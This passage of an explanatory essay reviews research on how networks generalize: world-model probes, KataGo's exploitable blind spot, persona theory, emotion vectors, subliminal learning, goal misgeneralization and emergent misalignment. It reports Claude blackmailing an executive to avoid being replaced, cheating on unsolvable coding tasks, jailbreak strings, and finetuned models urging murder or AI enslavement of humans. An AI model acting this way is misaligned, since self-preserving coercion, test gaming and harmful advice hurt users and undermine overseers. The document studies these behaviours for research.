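R is high if the copies treat two routes to the same board alike, and D is high if they distinguish different boards. Both scores are needed, because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect R and a D of zero. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means an uninformative network and 1 means a perfect one.

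Because orbits vary continuously, the researchers used an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the Newtonian state directly. They checked whether orbits that got similar outputs from the oracle also got similar outputs from the network. The network often gave different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. It also gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

### The force law that came out

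The researchers then tested for Newton's force directly. They finetuned the network on the true forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. They also finetuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the one that best described the network's predictions. Newton's law says that

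F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For two of five samples of predictions, the program returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula does not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law for all five samples when applied to the oracle, so the data and the search method were good enough.

Vafa's group concludes that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of a single finetuned network, and a search for formulas always returns something. If the formula changes from sample to sample, it seems safer to conclude that the predictions probably follow no simple law.

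The researchers also gave a smaller version of the task to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions and the true force at 10 of 450 moments, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to work that out. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models can apply a law they have certainly read about.

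### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Vafa's group also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board. A transformer trained on the moves of 20 million games predicted a legal next move 99.9% of the time, although it was never given the board. Its R was 0.70 and its D was 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained copy of the network finetuned on the same invented datasets. By this measure, learning to predict Othello moves did not make the network treat identical boards more alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

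An even simpler test used a walk along a line with up to five positions, where each token means a step left, a step right or no step. Every network predicted legal steps without error. Their scores were high on short lines and fell as the line got longer. At five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

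The networks seem to have learned which moves are legal next. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. When the researchers finetuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, their reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed the right set of moves. The probe gave similar evidence. The transformer's D was lower for pairs of boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for pairs with different ones (0.63), and the other four architectures showed the same pattern.

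Still, the networks learned a good deal about the board. When the researchers trained the transformer on a new task, deciding which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained copy. Its knowledge of legal moves evidently helped with other questions about the board, despite its low probe scores.

### Why the orbit network stopped short

Liu and colleagues, who later got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces, attribute part of the original failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together. Their examination of the original network's embeddings showed that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distance on which the force depends.

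Even with exact coordinates, the transformer still fitted ellipses when given a history of 100 positions. With a history of two, the force emerged clearly. But the network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

Finding the force in a network's activations is weaker evidence than seeing the network use it on a new problem, which the inductive bias probe tests for. The simulations were also simpler, because the sun's pull had the same strength in all of them, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

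### What the two cases have in common

Both networks could score very well on familiar inputs using a rule that differs from an expert's. KataGo can win ordinary games without judging rings correctly, because rings seldom arise. The orbit network can predict positions without calculating a force. The training loss did not penalize the difference, as with the shortcuts that image classifiers learn.

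The gaps came to light in different ways, however. KataGo failed at the task it was trained for, under the same rules, once an opponent searched for its weak points. People had used it since 2019, and apparently nobody had exploited this weakness before the researchers did. The orbit network kept predicting orbits well in new solar systems, and failed only when the researchers put it to a new use. People who only need the positions of planets can therefore rely on it with little risk, but a player who relies on KataGo's evaluation of a ring can lose the game.

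A low score on the probe also needs interpretation, unlike a lost game, because it depends on which state the researchers chose to test for. A network could organize its inputs in some other sensible way and still score badly. Vafa's group accepts that having to choose a state in advance is a limitation.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) combines the two approaches. It describes an attacker that plays legal moves against a model trained on sequences of game moves. One version picks the move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal move. Another picks the move that causes the largest error in the board position that a separate program reads from the model's activations.

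### Do people also rely on local rules?

One partly valid reply is that human experts use rules of thumb too. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early, weaker version of KataGo survived some attacks that beat later versions, probably because it made many unneeded defensive moves when it was ahead. Human beginners do the same because they can't tell when a defence is necessary, and a player who does this can avoid a trap without understanding it.

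To try to exclude such luck, Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and do substantially better, consistently and on purpose. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time.

But the comparison is not entirely fair to the programs. The attacking programs trained against a frozen copy of their opponent, which would repeat the same mistake as often as necessary, and nobody can train against a person that way. Human players may have blind spots that such a search would find, and the novice's wins show only that people don't share this one.

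People and networks differ more clearly in how they repair a gap. Tseng's group says it is easy to tell novice players how to defend against the cyclic attack, and that the variants are no harder for them. KataGo still lost to new variants after more than a year of training that included cyclic positions. This may be partly because nobody can explain a defense to KataGo in words, so it has to learn from examples alone.

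The reply is stronger in one way for the orbits, because Kepler was an expert without knowing Newton's law of force. Lacking that law therefore doesn't make the network worse than every human expert. A local rule can also be sound. Newton's law is local in time and holds for both planets and comets, whereas KataGo's way of judging groups fails when the stones form a ring.

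## Does training on human text make a model generalize as a person would?

KataGo learned from games against itself and the orbit network from simulations, so little in their training pushed them to reach answers as a person would. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but they handle new situations roughly as a person would only in some respects. When small changes to a story's wording changed its meaning, people's moral judgements changed much more than models' did. Models can also acquire preferences from lists of numbers that look meaningless to a reader.

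### Why predicting people might lead to resembling them

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and that token often depends on what somebody knows, wants or feels. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to take both characters' aims into account. A frustrated customer also writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts better if it represents which of the two is writing.

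Ilya Sutskever has made the stronger claim that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. If those processes are human minds, a good enough predictor should have learned a lot about how minds work, and might respond to new situations as a person would.

However, a predictor of many people need not resemble any of them. If the training text comes from many authors, the best possible prediction is a weighted average:

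P(next token | text so far) = Σₖ P(author k | text so far) · P(next token | text so far, author k)

Suppose half the people who wrote the training text always write "colour" and the other half always write "color". Before either spelling appears in a text, the best predictor gives each a probability of 50%, although no writer is undecided. Once the text contains "colour", the predictor gives that spelling nearly 100%. The predictor has to infer which group the writer belongs to, which the writer never has to do.

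### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed this objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author can pick 43 and 47 and multiply them to get 2,021. A model that reads the page from left to right gets 2,021 first and must factor it to predict the primes. If the primes have hundreds of digits, someone with a computer can still write the page easily, but predicting it is practically impossible.

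Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. A model trained on a scientific paper has to predict the results of the experiment, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to foresee. A person may spend days writing an essay, while a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Being able to predict a person's mistakes also doesn't necessarily mean being prone to them.

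Yudkowsky concludes first that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and second that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do, because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a person. The first conclusion is sound, and it contradicts the common belief that models trained on human text can't become more capable than people. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted the first conclusion, but several disputed the reasoning behind the second. One pointed out that the tasks people face also leave room for improvement beyond human ability.

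The impossible parts of a task have little influence on what a model learns. Training can't find weights that let a model factor huge numbers, so lists of such numbers with their factors don't push it towards an inhuman way of thinking. For many human mistakes, the easiest way to predict them may be to copy the faulty procedure. For example, some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and so calculate 52 − 38 as 26, and a model can predict this answer by doing the same.

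The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at the level of description where a language model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sensory input. The training task alone therefore doesn't settle how similar models and people are. Developers also train models on text written by other models and on human ratings of answers, so a chatbot in 2026 is no longer purely a predictor of human text, and whether it resembles people has to be tested.

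### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable networks are coming to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *platonic representation hypothesis*. To test it, they took captioned photographs and found which ones an image network represented as most similar. They then checked whether a language model also represented the matching captions as similar. Better language models matched image networks more closely, although the overlap was far from complete.

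In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues objected that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size, even without a real resemblance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items near each other. So the hypothesis may hold for local relationships, such as a cat being more like a dog than a bus, but not for the overall arrangement of concepts.

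Even if all networks converged on the same concepts, those might not be human concepts. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on how people categorize everyday things. The models' groupings broadly matched people's but poorly captured finer distinctions, such as people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers also scored each grouping by how much information it takes to specify an item's group and how much the items within a group vary. By this score the models compressed more efficiently than people, whose categories kept detail that the score penalizes. People use categories for more than compact storage, so a grouping that scores as inefficient may still serve them well.

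### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are a good place to look for similarity, since people write about them constantly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories, each about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each word's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. After some further cleaning, this gave each emotion a direction in the space of activations, called an *emotion vector*.

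The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In a message from a user who mentioned taking Tylenol for pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous strengthened activity along the "terrified" vector.

Psychologists often describe emotions by two dimensions, *valence* (how pleasant the emotion is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). The two directions along which the emotion vectors varied most were similar to these dimensions. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. This structure is present in human writing, and a model learns it by learning to predict that writing. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings would probably show the same structure.

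The vectors also affect what Claude does. The researchers tested this by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. In one test, Claude played an email assistant at a company and learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' usual size raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. In a set of programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strongly added it.

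These effects resemble how people expect desperate and calm people to behave. Even some of the odder results resemble human behavior. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot of anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test.

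The mechanism may still be very different from a human one. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the current or next phrase, whereas a person's mood can last for hours. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid or didn't express their feelings. The classifier did well on new dialogues of the same kind, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The researchers also stress that their results don't show that Claude feels anything.

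### A character learned from text

According to the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Finetuning then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues say the idea isn't new and that they aim to state it clearly and collect the evidence.

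Some of that evidence concerns how models generalize from unusual training data. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but included no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. It had apparently learned to play the character from a description alone. The persona selection model also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow, flawed task makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

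Chatbots also describe themselves in ways that suit a character in a book better than a computer program. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and once told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic had no reason to train it to want paperclips, so the goal probably came from those stories.

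Other behaviour looks much less like something any character would do. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine a character who would be persuaded by them.

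Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to poor execution. If a story's author wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C, a brilliant chemist in the story may say so too. Similarly, a model may be simulating a sensible assistant but lack the ability to do it well. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since one can attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the model's limitations. It also makes the theory less useful for predicting how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs. A person can easily copy a glitch token, and knowing that the Assistant is a helpful character wouldn't have led anyone to expect ChatGPT's replies.

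Another difficulty is that finetuning seems to change how the model predicts the user's text, as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide what to ask. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% as the next word and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, the model before finetuning usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

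Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Go programs can learn to pursue goals without any human examples, so a network can pursue goals without having a human character. Longer training on tasks with automatic rewards could make language models less like characters, although the researchers hadn't noticed such a change during 2025.

### Models as stand-ins for experimental participants

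If models generalized as people do, psychologists could run new experiments on them. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and GPT-3.5's. But such scenarios may be common in the training text, so the match doesn't show whether the model would agree with people about unfamiliar ones.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, therefore took 30 of the scenarios and greatly altered their meaning by changing a few words, or even one letter. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical. Four models rated both sets, ten times each. The instructions said that strange wordings were not mistakes. The table compares average ratings by people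 and by GPT-4o-mini.

| Original scenario and its change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |
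| Trying to find a lost briefcase's owner → its key | 3.36, −0.47 | 3.64, 3.74 |

Across all 30 scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama-3.1's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama finetuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25 points, hardly more than ordinary Llama. The correlation between people's and models' ratings was at least 0.97 for the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 for the reworded ones.

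Schröder and colleagues' result shows that a model can agree closely with people on familiar scenarios without the understanding it would need to agree with them on slightly different ones. They conclude that language models in general generalize by similarity of wording rather than of meaning. That is too strong, because all four models are now old and GPT-4o-mini was small even when it was new. Stronger models would probably notice that shaving someone differs from shaming them.

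Larger comparisons give mixed results too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace human participants with models. In the largest attempt, which covered 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so a positive result from a model is weak evidence that the effect exists. Models also tend to exaggerate the size of real effects.

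Models predict a person's answers better when they have detailed information about that person. In one project, researchers interviewed about 1,000 people at length and had a model answer a survey as each of them. The people took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The model matched their original answers 85% as often as their own second answers did. For example, if someone gave the same answer to 80% of the questions both times, the model would match about 68% of that person's original answers.

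Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to confirm a hypothesis combine simulated responses with real ones. In a simple version, N simulated people and n real people answer the same question. Write f for the model's answers and y for the real ones. The corrected average is

(1/N) · Σ f(simulated person) + (1/n) · Σ [ y − f(same real person) ]

Suppose the model's average rating is 3.0, but its ratings are 0.4 too high for the people who also answered. The corrected average is then 2.6. The 0.4 measures how far the model differs from people on this question, so the method doesn't have to assume that they are alike.

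### Preferences passed through numbers

A model can also learn from data in a way that no person would. In April 2026, *Nature* published experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues on what they call *subliminal learning*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told GPT-4.1, the *teacher*, to prefer a certain animal or tree, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then finetuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the *student*, on lists the teacher wrote. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

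The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. When the researchers made the teacher harmful, its students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. In Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, compares this to a class on basket weaving. The professor talks only about baskets but is privately an alcoholic and a gambler, and some of the students become addicted to alcohol and gambling too.

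The effect is easier to understand if the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. Suppose that a preference for owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input x, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student learns to copy those outputs by reducing the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by a positive multiple of

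Jᵀ · J · d

The dot product of this step with d shows whether the student moves towards the teacher. It equals the squared length of J·d, which can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever x is about. If the student starts with different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. In Cloud's experiments, the preference mainly passed between copies of the same model.

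The derivation applies to small changes and doesn't explain what the student learns internally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the effect comes from a single vector, similar to the emotion vectors in Claude. Telling a teacher to love cats shifts its activations in one direction, and training shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly acquired the preference. In one model, preferences for some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, didn't pass to students, and steering the model with those animals' vectors didn't change its favourite animal either.

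A steering vector can affect the numbers a model generates in ways that depend on that model's weights. Blank and colleagues steered two models, Qwen and OLMo, each with its own vector for a trait, and tested whether this helped the steered model predict text written by a model with the same trait. It reliably helped when the text came from the same model, but often didn't when it came from the other. The two models may have similar concepts of a cat that affect the numbers they generate in different ways.

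A shared origin is very helpful but not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested two families of small open models whose starting weights and training text they could compare. They measured how much more probability each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a control student did. The second column below shows how many students gave it more probability than every control did, and the last column shows the median gain among those students.

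| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

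Part of the signal is simply how often each number occurs. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference. The OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must matter more there. Students also learned from teachers of a different origin when they received the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but these include the probabilities of animal names, so the training signal is no longer meaningless to a reader.

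A preference learned from numbers can affect pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used the student model to interpret text prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. The same method didn't pass on a favourite colour or style.

### Which similarities shared text provides

Training on human text reliably gives a model many human concepts and knowledge of how people usually respond to familiar situations. Both appear in the text over and over, so a model that lacked them would have a higher loss. The influence of the "desperate" vector suggests that this knowledge also shapes what a model does in new situations of a familiar kind.

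Training on human text doesn't ensure that a model notices the distinctions people would in unusual cases, or that its answers vary as much as theirs. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried to teach a small Llama model the variety of human opinion by training it on survey questions and the share of people who chose each answer. On new questions from the same survey, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from about 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. How well this carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the original ones. Similar training on answers from a game show unintentionally weakened the model's creative writing.

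More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes like those in the moral scenarios, because interpreting a sentence correctly also helps them predict what follows. We have less reason to expect subliminal learning to disappear, because it depends on how gradient descent changes a particular set of weights. A model can correctly identify a list of numbers as unrelated to owls, and training on that list can still change which animal it names as its favourite.

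## Does behaviour taught in training carry over to new situations as intended?

Developers teach networks behaviour by giving examples of it or by rewarding it, and they usually check the result in situations similar to those in training. A network can behave as intended in those situations for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. One game-playing agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, and it learned to run to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. Training can also affect behaviour that developers didn't mean to change. After training on nothing but insecure code, a language model gave harmful answers to questions about marriage and boredom.

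### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

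This is *goal misgeneralization*: an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that gets stuck or dies has failed in a more ordinary way. To make the difference exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either it is trying to earn some reward R, or it is mechanically following some fixed rule d. Averaging over the possible rewards and rules gives

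p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · P(d)

An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. The researchers calculated these quantities only for a small grid world. In CoinRun, they interpreted the agent's behaviour as "move right", though further tests supported this interpretation over "move towards the wall".

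An agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it, so its score can be mistaken for partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco's group found similar behaviour in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze during training still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It's hard to call that a mistake, since a person who had seen only yellow lines might not know whether colour or shape mattered.

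In another game, agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

### Why skill can survive when the goal does not

Write π for an agent's way of playing and J(π) for the average reward it earns in training. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent gets the coin exactly when it reaches the end. So for every π,

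J_coin(π) = J_end(π)

Rewarding the agent for the coin therefore changes its weights in the same way as rewarding it for reaching the end, so training didn't teach it to tell the two apart. Training did give the agent thousands of varied lessons in getting past obstacles, because a program generated the levels and the obstacles kept changing. An agent that couldn't jump over a monster lost reward whichever goal it was pursuing.

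Inductive bias then determines which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They compare this to evolution, which selects for having descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

A few training levels where the coin isn't at the end can be enough to teach an agent to pursue the coin instead of just running to the end. Suppose 2% of levels are like this, and an agent that always runs to the end hits the coin by accident in half of them. That agent misses only 1% of the available reward. Yet Langosco's group found that agents trained with 2% of these levels in the mix pursued the coin far more reliably than agents trained with none.

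Training examples that break a misleading pattern don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Maze agents, however, kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

But someone has to think of the exceptions, which is easier when the goal is to get a coin than when it is something like being helpful. *CoinRun* describes a partial alternative, in which an agent kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

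### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training levels in CoinRun left the goal ambiguous, but examples of insecure code seem to teach something much more specific. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each reply contained only code, with a security flaw that neither the request nor the reply mentioned. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks.

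The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told a user who'd had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey in which experts found the result highly unexpected.

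Betley and colleagues compared these models with others that they had trained on three control datasets:

- In one, the replies contained secure code.
- In another, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- In the third, the model complied with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

None of these datasets produced similar misalignment. The second is the most informative because it kept the same code and changed only the apparent reason for writing it. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent implied by the examples. Results from the third suggest that training on insecure code had not simply removed the model's safety training. Models trained on that code still mostly refused openly harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

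The effect also depends on how a question is formatted. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. It often chose numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They then finetuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences without the instruction. The resulting models gave the most harmful answers when a question included the same kind of formatting instructions as the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave more harmful answers when they had to write them as Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. Tests that use only ordinary questions can therefore miss the problem.

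Emergent misalignment can also occur without the finetuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder without that finetuning became misaligned after training on insecure code. Because the model answered everything with code, the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, and it was sometimes hard to tell a harmful answer from an insecure program.

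### How common is it?

The headline figures depend heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate is 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on the 48 the researchers had fixed in advance.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a much broader test. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. If r is how often a model behaves badly, the shift is

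(r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, is a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift over eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
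| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The large shifts in deception are partly due to the formula, because the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of those items. A shift of 0.425 means that a model that started at 60% rose to 77%.

When copies of the models were trained on good answers to the same prompts, they hardly changed, so the bad answers were responsible for the shift. The two newest models shifted least, which doesn't fit well with Betley's finding that more capable models are more susceptible. Qwen3.8 may be a special case, because the finetuning method adjusts only some parts of a model and left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's high score is also uncertain, because the model lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, and some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

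A single rate also doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. Training on insecure code produced no harmful answers to the original eight questions, but it shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18 across the eight models. Among pairs of finetuned models with the same rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

It's also unclear how easily good data can undo the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again.

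### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. According to one, the examples are evidence about who is writing. This fits the persona selection model, in which finetuning selects one of the characters a model learned to simulate in pretraining. In terms of probability, each example changes the odds that the writer is malicious:

new odds = old odds × P(example | malicious writer) / P(example | honest writer)

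Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to slip a flaw into someone's code. After three such replies, odds of 1 to 1,000 that the programmer is malicious become even. If the user asked for the flaw, honest and malicious programmers would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would stay about the same. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation, but a similar effect would explain why the harmless classroom request made such a difference.

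The other explanation is that the spread is a side effect of how training changes weights. Imagine a model whose harmfulness is a·p + b·t, where the feature p is active in every answer and t is active only in answers about code. Suppose a and b start at 0, both features have the value 1 when the subject is code, and training raises the total from 0 to 1. Gradient descent changes a and b equally, so each ends up at 0.5. On any other subject only p is active, so the harmfulness there is 0.5, even though every training example was about code. If p is twice as strong as t, the harmfulness on other subjects is 0.8. It would stay at 0 only if training changed b alone, and nothing in the training data favours that over changing both.

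Adding good answers on other subjects to the training data would favour a model that writes insecure code but behaves well elsewhere. In a study of mixed training data, Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

Some direct evidence suggests that the broad solution is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite Soligo and others (2026), who found that models reach general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one subject, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's group trained a model on risky financial advice, varying the size of the training steps in several ways, to look for a version that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful case. This doesn't prove that a narrow solution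 is impossible to reach, since all the runs may have ended up at much the same solution.

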